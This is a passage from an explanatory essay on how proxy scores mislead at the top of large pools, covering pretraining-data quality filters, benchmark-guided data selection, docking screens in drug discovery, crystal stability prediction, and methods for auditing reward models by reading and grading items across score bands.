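The labels record only where each document came from, not how good it is, so the choice of reference set determines what counts as good. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the reference set of DCLM-fastText, a widely used filter. The set combines artificial instructions and answers written for training chatbots with popular answers from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". Some other filters use grades instead of a reference set. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller classifier learned to predict the grades.

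These filters are much less selective than the publisher's shortlist. If a filter keeps the top fraction k of documents, their average score quantile is 1 − k/2, the same as for best-of-N with N = 2/k − 1. Keeping 10% therefore corresponds to best-of-19, and keeping 1% to best-of-199.

### An early sign that stricter isn't always better

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tested the common assumption that discarding more of a crawl always leaves better text. He trained a classifier to tell ordinary web pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. He then built six training sets from the crawl, discarding 41% of documents for the most lenient and 93% for the strictest. He started with more of the crawl when the filter was stricter, so each set contained 40 GB of text after filtering.

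Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on 13 language tasks. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell. On almost every task, at least one more lenient filter beat the strictest one, though the best setting varied and several tasks showed no clear trend. The error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, not variation between training runs. GPT-3's developers had discarded about 98.7% of their crawl with a filter of this type, more than Gao did in any of his tests.

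Gao suspected that the filter was discarding good text that didn't resemble OpenWebText2, such as books. To check, he trained a second classifier to tell books from OpenWebText pages and applied it to each filtered set. He reasoned that if the filter favoured good writing in general, the share of book-like text should rise as the filter removed junk. Instead, the share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Abstracts of medical papers showed a similar pattern but dropped earlier.

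The result fits his suspicion, but the second classifier compares books with OpenWebText, so the average book score can fall just because OpenWebText-like pages become more common. Suppose a crawl is 80% junk, 10% book-like and 10% OpenWebText-like, and the second classifier gives these book scores of 0.5, 1 and 0. The average is 0.5. If a filter removes all the junk and leaves 30% book-like text and 70% OpenWebText-like text, the average falls to 0.3, although the share of book-like text has tripled.

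Gao also did not test whether putting the missing text back would restore accuracy. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a task based on passages from books, fell well after the book measure did. He attributes the delay to differences between the task and the book collection. He attributes the overall decline to regressional Goodhart, but the loss of whole kinds of text points to a biased sample rather than ordinary noise.

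### Better test results, worse predictions of the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with several reference sets, training models with 350 million parameters. Their main test was ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Accuracy generally improved as they kept a smaller share of the crawl, except when the reference set was mathematical web pages. In that case, accuracy dipped when the filter was very strict, and they suggest that the selected text had become too specialised.

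They also measured each model's loss on the reference set itself, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. If the filter selects text that resembles the reference set, stricter filtering should lower this loss. With most reference sets, the loss fell at first and then rose as filtering became stricter. With two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The loss kept falling only when the reference set was ARC-Easy questions.

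The reason lies in what the classifier estimates. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of documents from both sources gives a document the score

s = r / (r + c),

where r is the document's density in the reference set and c is its density in the crawl. A document with densities of 0.010 and 0.010 gets a score of 0.5. One with densities of 0.001 and 0.0001 gets 0.001/0.0011 ≈ 0.91. The second document ranks higher, although it is ten times rarer in the reference set, because it is a hundred times rarer in the crawl.

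A simplified crawl shows how this produces a loss that falls and then rises. Suppose the reference set is half news reports and half worked explanations. The crawl is 50% news reports, 5% worked explanations and 45% spam. News reports get a score of 0.5, worked explanations get 0.91 and spam gets 0. If the developer breaks ties at random, the selected text changes as follows:

| Share of crawl kept | Spam | News reports | Worked explanations |
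|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 55% | 0% | 91% | 9% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Selecting the top 10% of the text gives the same mix as the reference set. Selecting only the top 5% leaves out the news reports, so a model trained on that selection will predict half the reference set badly, though its scores on tests of worked explanations could still improve.

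Nait Saada and colleagues found the same split in a real reference set, a collection of knowledge-rich web pages. They divided the pages into tenths by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. Further training on the top tenth also improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, while the same amount of training on the whole reference set didn't.

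So a strict filter in effect discards the part of the reference set that looks most like the ordinary web. This often helps, because text that resembles the crawl is more likely to be poor. But the score can't distinguish bad text from good text that happens to be common.

In another experiment, a second, stricter round of filtering improved accuracy. Nait Saada and colleagues used a collection of chatbot instructions to select the top 20% of a crawl and treated this selection as a new, much larger reference set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy. When they used it to filter the crawl again and trained a model on the top 1%, accuracy rose to 53.8%. Because the new reference set was itself filtered web text, the experiment doesn't show that filtered pages are better than carefully chosen ones.

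The very top of the ranking also had a problem that doesn't show up in the accuracy results. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on separate bands of the ranking and measured how well each model predicted text from every band. Models trained on the middle bands predicted text from the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5% did. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more varied.

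### Style and length as stand-ins for quality

A classifier can use any difference between the two sources of its training sample. The chatbot instructions in this experiment were shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short documents higher scores. Nait Saada and colleagues tried to remove this bias by changing the lengths of the instructions, but this didn't work. The bias disappeared when they chose shorter web pages for the other half of the sample.

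Filters based on grades have similar weaknesses. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers that grade educational value. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed a threshold of 3 after scoring 2 or less before the rewrite.

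Rewriting may have made some pages clearer, or added and removed information by mistake, so some of the increase may not be an error. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked people to grade 100 pages by the rules the language model had used. The human grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages. Still, the gap suggests that some of the errors were already in the grades used to train the classifier.

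### Does filtering still pay as compute grows?

Gao and Nait Saada and colleagues had so much web text that even a strict filter left enough to train on. When the crawl is limited, a developer who keeps only 2% of it must train on less text or repeat it many times. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this case in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared it with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. For each version, they trained models of several sizes and repeated the text for as long as doing so helped.

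When models were trained with little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. For a model with 15 million parameters, it looked unlikely ever to match four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave better results than all five. Mohri and colleagues judged the models mainly by their loss on three cleaner text collections. Benchmark results were much noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

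The strictest filter in this test, DCLM-Baseline, adds a quality classifier to a series of simpler rules. It left only about 14 million tokens, which might have explained its poor result. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested it again with 100 million tokens, but a large enough model, trained for long enough, still did better when trained on the unfiltered text.

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added random strings of letters and extra web pages with their words shuffled to the training data. Both kinds of junk made small models worse, but the damage shrank as the models grew. A 330-million-parameter model even did better with moderate amounts of shuffled pages than without them. The researchers suggest that a large model can learn to treat junk as a separate kind of text, and can still learn from a shuffled page which words occur together.

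They don't expect this tolerance to cover false statements in text that otherwise looks good. In a small check, they searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the right answer were more than ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. The check relied on another language model's judgement and favoured subjects with rare keywords, so it provides little evidence about false claims on other topics.

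Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered web text with text filtered by RefinedWeb, a set of rules that doesn't include a quality classifier. In samples of up to 10 billion tokens, the amount of training needed for unfiltered text to give better results grew faster than the sample. If this trend continued to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, filtering would become unnecessary at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs of 2025. That crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample tested, and the projection doesn't show when a quality classifier would stop helping. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is scarce.

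*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a more gradual version of the same trend. The best share of the crawl to keep rose from 3% for training runs of 10²⁰ operations to 30% for runs of 10²³, though 10²³ is beyond the range of the main experiments. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for such a trend with their own filters and found none distinguishable from noise. They think extrapolation probably explains the disagreement.

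These results don't show that high-scoring pages are worse than random ones. Mohri and colleagues found that low-scoring pages also contain useful training material, and that including them doesn't harm a large model. Bad explanations on a textbook publisher's shortlist do cause harm, because each one takes the place of a good one.

### Small training runs as a guide

Full-size training runs are too expensive to repeat for every possible filter, so developers train small models on each version of the data and use the version that gives the best results for the full-size run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 23 data recipes, which differed in their sources, filters and removal of repeated text.

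They found that which dataset wins a small-model test can depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. In one comparison, a small model did better on DCLM's data than on a version with stricter removal of repeated text, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the result. Researchers usually train all the small models with the same settings to make the comparison fair. But the team that builds the large model will tune its settings to the chosen data, so a dataset can lose the small test just because the shared settings don't suit it.

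A single training step shows how the order can flip. For a learning rate η, the improvement in the loss is approximately

aη − bη²/2,

where a measures how closely the step follows the direction that improves the test loss, and b measures how sharply the loss curves upward along the step. Suppose recipe A has a = 1 and b = 30, while recipe B has a = 0.9 and b = 10. At η = 0.001, A improves the loss by 0.00099 and B by 0.00090. At η = 0.02, A improves it by 0.014 and B by 0.016. Recipe A wins at any rate below 0.01, and B wins above it.

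Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small test models at learning rates typically 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared the rankings from small models with those from a larger model tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at the usual rates and above 0.92 at rates under 0.0001. The small model's losses are worse at such low rates, but the developer only needs them to rank the recipes.

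The largest models in these tests had 1 billion parameters, and each trained on its text only once. A lower learning rate may not help when the best recipe really depends on the size of the model. In the experiments by Mohri and colleagues, 15-million-parameter models performed better with most of the filters than without them, but 330-million-parameter models performed best with no filter.

The finding also makes the earlier filtering experiments harder to interpret. Gao used the same settings at every level of strictness, as Nait Saada and colleagues apparently did for models of the same size. Some of the rise and fall in accuracy could be due to how well those settings suited each set of documents, but we can't tell how much from either experiment.

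### What benchmark scores can show about document quality

A benchmark comparison can show that one collection of text trains a better model than another for a given set of tests, size and settings. It is much weaker evidence about individual documents. A filter that removed the worst half of a crawl and ranked the rest at random would improve the results, even though its top-ranked pages would be no better than the others it kept. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering is useful mainly because it removes bad text, and advise against using it to pick out a tiny "golden" subset.

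The choice of benchmark also influences which documents seem good. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests this directly with a filter that ranks web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. To prevent cheating, the researchers filtered with only the practice questions of each benchmark and removed test questions from the crawl. Models trained on the selected pages needed less than half the computing power to reach the same average score as models trained on DCLM-Baseline, but their broader abilities were weaker. When the researchers filtered with 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat models trained with the usual filters on the original tests, so part of the gain wasn't specific to one set of questions.

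Most filters depend on benchmarks less openly. DCLM tried several reference sets for its filter and chose the one that gave the best benchmark results. Its scores on those benchmarks are therefore likely to be somewhat too high because of the optimizer's curse, and its filter favors text that helps models answer exam-style questions.

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that preference by training a classifier to assess accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. They used it to select English and French web text for models with up to 24 billion parameters. A language model used as a judge tended to rate the writing of early versions above that of comparable models, but their benchmark scores were well below those of competing models.

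Filtering for good prose may not have caused the final models' lower benchmark scores. In a preliminary test, small models trained on the top 10% of pages by Godey and colleagues' classifier did about as well on five benchmarks as those trained on FineWeb-Edu, and both did better than models trained on unfiltered text. The final models also differed from their competitors in the amount and kind of training, and the 24-billion-parameter model was still improving when training stopped.

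Leaked benchmark questions are another reason to doubt high scores. When Godey and colleagues planted benchmark questions in a sample of web pages, the DCLM classifier ranked every one from two well-known tests in its top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, any such question already on the web would become about 20 times as common in the training text. A model could then score higher because it had seen the questions, even if the other selected pages were no better.

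Checking for exact copies of the questions doesn't solve the whole problem. Godey and colleagues continued training one of their models on a mix that deliberately included benchmark test questions. Its accuracy also rose on some benchmarks outside that mix, by up to 17 points, while the judge rated its writing lower for coherence, style and originality.

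## What happens when top-ranked molecules and materials are tested?

Chemists can order a top-ranked molecule and measure whether it binds to the intended protein, and materials scientists can check a predicted crystal with a slower, more exact calculation. Both fields can therefore independently check the highest-ranked items from very large pools, whereas nobody can measure how much a single web page helps a language model.

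Much of the evidence comes from docking, a calculation of how well a molecule fits a protein. A docking program places the molecule in many positions and shapes inside a pocket on the protein's surface. For each one, it estimates an energy from the electrical forces, the contacts between atoms and the energy needed to remove water from the molecule. The molecule's docking score is the lowest energy found, so lower scores are better.

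A docking score is a proxy score computed from a formula that people wrote. Its errors come from simplified physics, whereas a learned evaluator's errors come partly from gaps in its labelled sample. Docking's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to that of a reward model or text filter. However, a scoring error at the top of a ranking is equally harmful whatever its cause, so the effect of pool size applies to learned evaluators too. Chemists also tune docking settings on a small set of known binders, which can miss rare failures just as a labelled sample can.

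### Rare artifacts in billion-molecule libraries

Chemists call their pool a library. Since 2016, the number of molecules they can readily buy has grown from 3.5 million to over 29 billion, because suppliers now list molecules that nobody has made yet but they can make to order. In a 2023 study, chemists examined how a docking ranking changes with library size. They docked 344 million molecules to the dopamine receptor D4, 1.4 billion to the σ2 receptor and 1.7 billion to a serotonin receptor. They then drew random subsets of each library, from 100,000 molecules up to more than a billion for the largest libraries, and compared the 5,000 top-ranked molecules in each.

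Beyond a million molecules, each tenfold increase in library size improved the scores near the top by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. The very best score improved faster, but when chemists inspected the molecules responsible, they found that the high scores resulted from weaknesses in the scoring formula. Some of the molecules docked to D4 were bent into shapes that take too much energy to hold. For σ2, the program had underestimated the energy needed to strip water from some molecules, and had scored others in the wrong tautomer, a form with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place.

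In the σ2 screen, over 98% of the top 100 molecules were in the wrong tautomeric form. Such artifacts almost disappeared below about the 100,000th place. The first 100,000 places make up less than 0.01% of the library, so the best of 100 randomly chosen molecules would come from them less than 1% of the time. Many other molecules also score too well because the scoring formula is approximate, but these errors are spread more evenly down the list.

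Because artifacts are so rare, checks before a screen tend to miss them. For the serotonin receptor, one check used 47 known binders and 2,050 similar molecules that probably don't bind. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, the chance that those 2,050 include even one is only about 2%. The kind of artifact also changes from protein to protein, so correcting the formula for one screen may not prevent artifacts in the next.

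The number of molecules a laboratory can test stays about the same as the library grows. If 10 in every million molecules are artifacts and these all rank first, a laboratory that tests the top 100 molecules will test 10 artifacts from a library of a million. A library of a billion would contain 10,000 artifacts, so all 100 molecules tested would be artifacts.

The chemists also simulated this with less extreme assumptions. They drew the scores of ordinary molecules from a normal distribution and the artifacts' scores from one of two other distributions. In both cases, artifacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew. This result assumes that artifacts tend to score much better than other molecules. The σ2 screen supports that assumption, but the evidence comes only from inspecting the structures. If a molecule was scored as the wrong tautomer, its score is unfounded, but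 the real molecule might still bind.

The chemists suggest spreading the tests down the ranking. In their simulation, they picked 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on through five ranges ending at the millionth place. For larger libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts among the 100 chosen from 100% to between 25% and 50%. In the simple example with 10,000 artifacts at the top, it would reduce the share only to 60%, because the artifacts would fill the first three ranges. Spreading the tests misses few additional binders if ordinary molecules in all five ranges are about equally likely to bind.

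### Hit rates in the laboratory

Chemists had tested about 500 molecules against each of D4 and σ2, drawn from across the range of docking scores. The hit rate, the share of tested molecules that bind, rose as scores improved and then levelled off. Testing some lower-ranked molecules in place of higher-ranked ones therefore doesn't reduce the hit rate, as long as their scores stay in the range where it is flat.

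Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*, asked whether larger libraries give better results in the laboratory. They docked 1.7 billion molecules to AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. An earlier screen of the same enzyme had used 99 million molecules and tested 44. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and found more potent inhibitors (molecules that block the enzyme). It also found 50 times as many inhibitors, though it tested 35 times as many molecules. Hit rates and binding strength improved steadily with docking score.

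The doubling is a rough estimate because the smaller screen tested only 44 molecules. If 10% of the molecules that screen selected really bind, a test of 44 would find one to eight binders about 96% of the time, for a measured hit rate of 2% to 18%. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate became stable only when a sample had several hundred molecules. In the commentary *virtual screening validated*, medchemash suggests testing more than 100 molecules as a practical minimum.

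A larger library can have a higher hit rate even though artifacts take over the top of its ranking, because the laboratory didn't simply test the molecules with the best scores. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, the chemists in both AmpC screens considered only molecules that should carry a negative charge, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. This excluded any artifact without that charge, however well it scored. Chemists also commonly look at the structures before ordering anything, which can catch some of the remaining artifacts.

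The larger library also contains more good molecules, about 17 times as many above any given score if it has the same mix as the smaller one. Where hit rate rises with score, a laboratory that can avoid the artifacts can then choose all its molecules from a better-scoring range. Artifacts may also be less of a problem for AmpC than for σ2. The higher hit rate is therefore good evidence for docking a larger library and choosing carefully from the results, but it doesn't measure what would happen if a laboratory ordered the top 100 molecules without filtering them.

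In some tests, the calibration curve falls much earlier. *Harnessing Protein-Ligand Interaction Fingerprints to Predict New Scaffolds of RIPK1 Inhibitors* docked molecules from ChEMBL, a database of published measurements, to the protein RIPK1. Within the best-scoring 15%, the share of inactive molecules rose steadily as the scores improved. Artifacts as rare as those in the σ2 screen couldn't cause such a broad decline, so docking scores were probably inaccurate for ordinary molecules here. Chemists designed many published molecules to bind to something, so this set also differs from a made-to-order library.

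### Learned evaluators that predict docking scores

Although docking one molecule is fast, docking billions takes a lot of computing. The σ2 screen took about 740,000 computing hours. Chemists therefore dock a sample, train a model to predict the scores, and then dock only the molecules the model ranks highly. *Deep docking, part 2*, by Pandey, Sajed and colleagues (2026), describes one such system.

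In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025) laboratory-tested molecules that a model had shortlisted. First, they docked one million random molecules to the dopamine receptor D2 and labelled the best-scoring 1% as "virtual actives". They trained a classifier to recognise virtual actives from their chemical structure and used it to score 3.5 billion molecules. They then used conformal prediction, which controls the rate of wrong predictions, to select about 24 million of these, and docked the 5 million with the most confident predictions.

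In this search, the classifier can mispredict a molecule's docking score, and even a correctly predicted score may not reflect actual binding.

The classifier did well at predicting which molecules would pass the docking threshold. Of the 5 million molecules, 49% passed, compared with 1% of random molecules. The other 51% were the classifier's false positives, but they did little harm because docking all 5 million identified them. To measure how many high-scoring molecules the classifier missed, Luttens and colleagues tested it on a library of 235 million molecules that already had docking scores. At its strictest setting, it kept about 1% of the library, including 64% of the 10,000 best-scoring molecules for D2 and 80% for another receptor, A2A. Some of the molecules it missed may have been artifacts, in which case missing them did no harm.

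Docking did much worse at predicting binding. The researchers tested 31 top-ranked molecules in the laboratory, and 2 bound to D2. With so few tests, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 21%. The test was also demanding, because the researchers had chosen molecules unlike known dopamine drugs, and testing at a single concentration could miss weak binders. Even a perfect classifier would not have solved this problem, because it would only have reproduced the docking ranking. Luttens and colleagues note that the hit rate was similar to that of earlier screens with smaller libraries, and suggest that the accuracy of docking may now limit progress.

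The large library was more useful when the researchers searched for molecules that bind to both D2 and A2A, which are very hard to find in a small library. Fewer than 0.02% of randomly chosen molecules had good docking scores for both receptors, compared with 3.8% of the 5 million that the classifiers ranked highest. The researchers tested 45 of these and found one that bound to both receptors, though only weakly.

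The classifier was most confident about molecules that resembled the virtual actives in its training sample, which made the core structures in its shortlist less varied. For D2, 23% of molecules in the top 1% of the docking ranking had a core structure that no other molecule there shared, compared with 13% in the top 1% of the classifier's ranking, although the classifier's top molecules were not significantly more alike overall. A learned evaluator can therefore narrow the search somewhat even when its training sample is random.

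### High correlation, poor recall at the top

*A database for large-scale docking and experimental results* (2025) tests whether such models find the best-scoring molecules. Hall, Tummino and colleagues trained models to predict docking scores for AmpC and tested them on 100 million other molecules. The best model was trained on a million random molecules, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real docking scores. The true top 0.01% of the test set contained 10,000 molecules, and the model put only 8.4% of them in its own top 0.01%.

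A random list of the same length would contain about one of those molecules, so 840 is a very large improvement on chance. But it is fewer than expected from the correlation. If the predictions and docking scores were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.86 would put about 28% of the true top 0.01% in the model's top 0.01%. The model was therefore much worse at the extreme than expected from its average accuracy, even though its training sample was fair.

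Changing the training sample helped a great deal. Hall and colleagues trained other models on 100,000 molecules, 80% from the best-scoring 1% of the library and 20% from the rest. They measured recall with a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the molecules of interest appear earlier in the model's ranking.

| Training sample of 100,000 | Correlation with docking scores | Recall of the top 0.01% by docking | Recall of known AmpC inhibitors |
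|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 80% from the top 1% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Training on a deliberately biased sample thus made the evaluator less accurate on average but much better at selecting molecules. The sample contained far more examples of the differences between good and excellent molecules, and enough ordinary ones to show what a poor molecule looks like. In a related search of the serotonin-receptor library, an evaluator trained on the mixed sample found 62% of the best molecules, compared with 60% for one trained only on molecules from the top 1% and 53% for one trained on a random sample.

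The publisher couldn't easily copy this, because it would need to know which explanations are in the top 1% before sending them to the teachers. Hall and colleagues could draw such a sample because they already had docking scores for the whole library. They also warn that many test molecules resembled training molecules, so the models would probably do worse on molecules less like those in the training set.

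### Learned evaluators that predict binding

Some newer models skip docking and predict how a protein and a molecule fit together from patterns in known structures. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared two of these models with docking on 1,293 high-ranking molecules that had been tested against AmpC, including 247 inhibitors. A docking score ranked a random inhibitor above a random inactive molecule 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2's predicted binding strength and 60.5% for an AlphaFold 3 confidence score.

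Docking had already selected these molecules, so their docking scores varied less than those of a random sample. That should have made them harder for docking to separate, yet it still did best. The result varies by protein. For D4, an earlier version of the paper, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, found docking and Boltz-2 about equally good, at roughly 71%. Neither comparison suggests that learned evaluators generally rank top candidates better than hand-built formulas do.

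### Re-scoring with an independent method

Some top-ranked molecules are artifacts, which score well only because of a weakness in the scoring method, and a sufficiently different method may not share that weakness. In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024), Wu and colleagues re-scored top-ranked molecules with two other physical calculations. One models the water around the molecule differently, and the other estimates the binding energy through a detailed simulation. On existing results for nine proteins, re-scoring lowered the ranks of high-ranking molecules that don't bind and had relatively little effect on those that do. *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments, compares this with the laboratory practice of combining several physical methods to avoid being misled by any one of them.

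*Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors* reports six confirmed hits among 88 molecules tested against a bacterial enzyme. Neither of the scores used to choose the molecules could separate the hits from the rest. When the researchers re-scored all 88 with the detailed binding simulation, all six hits were in the top 12, which has about a one in 600,000 chance of happening in a random order. But they re-scored the molecules after they knew the test results, so this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

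How the second score is used also matters. Suppose a billion-molecule library has 10,000 artifacts at the top of its ranking, and a second method rejects 95% of them. If the laboratory removes the rejected molecules and keeps the original order, the 500 remaining artifacts will still fill its entire list of 100. Ranking the molecules by the second score avoids this if the artifacts have no advantage under the second method. But detailed simulations are too slow for millions of molecules. If the laboratory can simulate only a few thousand and takes them all from the top of the original ranking, every one will be an artifact, so it also has to include some from further down.

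Re-scoring is less reliable at catching ordinary docking errors. For example, both methods may overrate the same molecules if they start from the same wrong model of the protein.

### Crystals near the stability threshold

Materials scientists search for new crystals that are stable, meaning they won't break down into other materials. A crystal is stable if no combination of competing materials with the same elements has a lower energy. They usually calculate the energy with density functional theory, a method based on quantum mechanics. This method is too slow for very large pools of candidates, so they train models on crystals with known energies and use the slower method only on candidates that look promising based on the models' predictions. Its results are approximate, and a crystal calculated to be stable may still be hard to make.

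Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark, tests how well models find stable crystals in such a search. It showed that a model with a low average error can still produce many false positives if many candidates have energies close to the boundary between stable and unstable.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 stable crystals with energies 0.02 electronvolts per atom below the stability boundary, and 10,000 unstable ones 0.02 above it. A model makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.04, so its average absolute error is about 0.03. It will classify about 690 of the stable crystals and 3,090 of the unstable ones as stable, so only 18% of the crystals it selects will be stable. If the unstable crystals were 0.2 above the boundary instead, the same model would reject practically all of them, even though its average absolute error would be the same.

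Unlike docking artifacts, these false positives come from small, ordinary errors, so a stricter cutoff helps. If the scientists in this example keep only crystals with predicted energies at least 0.08 below the boundary, they keep about 67 stable and 62 unstable crystals, which raises the stable share from 18% to 52%. In the σ2 screen, a stricter cutoff would have had the opposite effect, because artifacts became more common toward the top.

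## How can one find out what an evaluator values across the whole dataset?

Chemists found the artifacts in the σ2 screen by inspecting the molecules at the top of the ranking. The owner of any ranked pool can inspect its top items in the same way. Scoring takes little compute, so the owner can also learn a lot before collecting many new grades, for example by scoring altered copies of items and comparing the results.

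### Reading both ends of a complete ranking

A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so it is possible to score every one-token answer to a question. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten open reward models that had good scores on RewardBench. Four came from Google's Gemma 2 language models and six from Meta's Llama 3 family, and they had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

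1. Choose a question with a very short answer, here "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Score every token in the vocabulary as the answer. This meant about 256,000 tokens for Gemma models and 128,000 for Llama models, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.
3. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list.
4. Reword the question and repeat.

Two reward models from the same developer gave very different lists:

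| | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Near the bottom | violent crimes, slurs, "Hitler" | fragments of computer code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

("Sonder" is a word that a writer invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

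Several reward models gave very low scores to ordinary words for groups of people. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, but they didn't have the training records to test this. If they are right, the low scores come from a biased sample, with too few acceptable answers that contain these words.

Rewording the question helps to separate an evaluator's judgement of an answer from a general tendency to score certain words highly. Replacing "greatest" with "best" hardly changed the rankings. Replacing it with "worst" should roughly have reversed them, but many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After Christian and colleagues allowed for how positive or negative each word was, the effect of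 word frequency was still clear in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

An odd ranking isn't necessarily wrong, so Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with human choices. They had the reward models score more than 7,000 things from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. On average, a reward model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th in the models' average ranking. The visitors weren't a representative group and saw pictures with the names, so their ranking is only a rough standard, but differences this large still show which items to examine.

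The method can score every possible answer only when answers are one token long. Llama's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers, too many to score one by one. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues therefore used a search algorithm, which finds high-scoring answers but can't guarantee finding the highest. For the small Gemma model, the best single token scored 4.6, while a three-token answer, "LIFE" with asterisks before it and a full stop after it, scored 9.4. One-token answers are also unlike most of what these reward models score in use, so a strange result among them may be harmless.

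A publisher that has already scored its whole pool of explanations could read fifty from each end of the ranking in an afternoon. This might reveal a shortlist full of long, repetitive texts, but it would miss good explanations in the middle, where the best ones were in the length example.

### Where the differences between reward models came from

A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested the same ten reward models with 54 wordings of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. It used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). When the question asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for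 the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The researchers then looked at Llama and Gemma language models that had not been trained as reward models. These models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the same words as answers, even before any training to follow instructions. The preference data therefore can't be the only source of a reward model's values. An audit that examines only the labelled sample would miss any values that come from the underlying language model.

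### Grading a sample from each score band

Estimating the calibration curve requires grades, not just the impressions one gets from reading a list. Suppose the publisher can obtain grades for 250 more explanations. If it draws them at random from the million, on average only 2.5 will come from the top 1%, and there is a 97.5% chance that none will come from the top hundred.

The publisher can instead divide the ranking into five bands that get narrower toward the top, and draw 50 explanations at random from each. The teachers should grade them in mixed order, without seeing the scores. The results might look like this:

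| Places in the ranking | Good among 50 graded | Share good |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 15 | 30% |
| 101–1,000 | 40 | 80% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 35 | 70% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 25 | 50% |
| 100,001–1,000,000 | 10 | 20% |

This is a rough calibration curve, and it also determines how the winner's value changes with pool size. The score works well until the top hundred, where the share of good explanations drops from 80% to 30%. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with 50 grades per band, two bands usually have to differ by about 20 percentage points before the difference is clear.

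To estimate the quality of the whole pool, the publisher must weight each band by its size:

0.9 × 20% + 0.09 × 50% + 0.009 × 70% + 0.0009 × 80% + 0.0001 × 30% ≈ 23%.

Averaging the 250 grades without weights would give 50%, because more than half of them come from the top 1%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with under 3 for 250 random grades, so the publisher gives up some precision about the whole pool to learn about the top.

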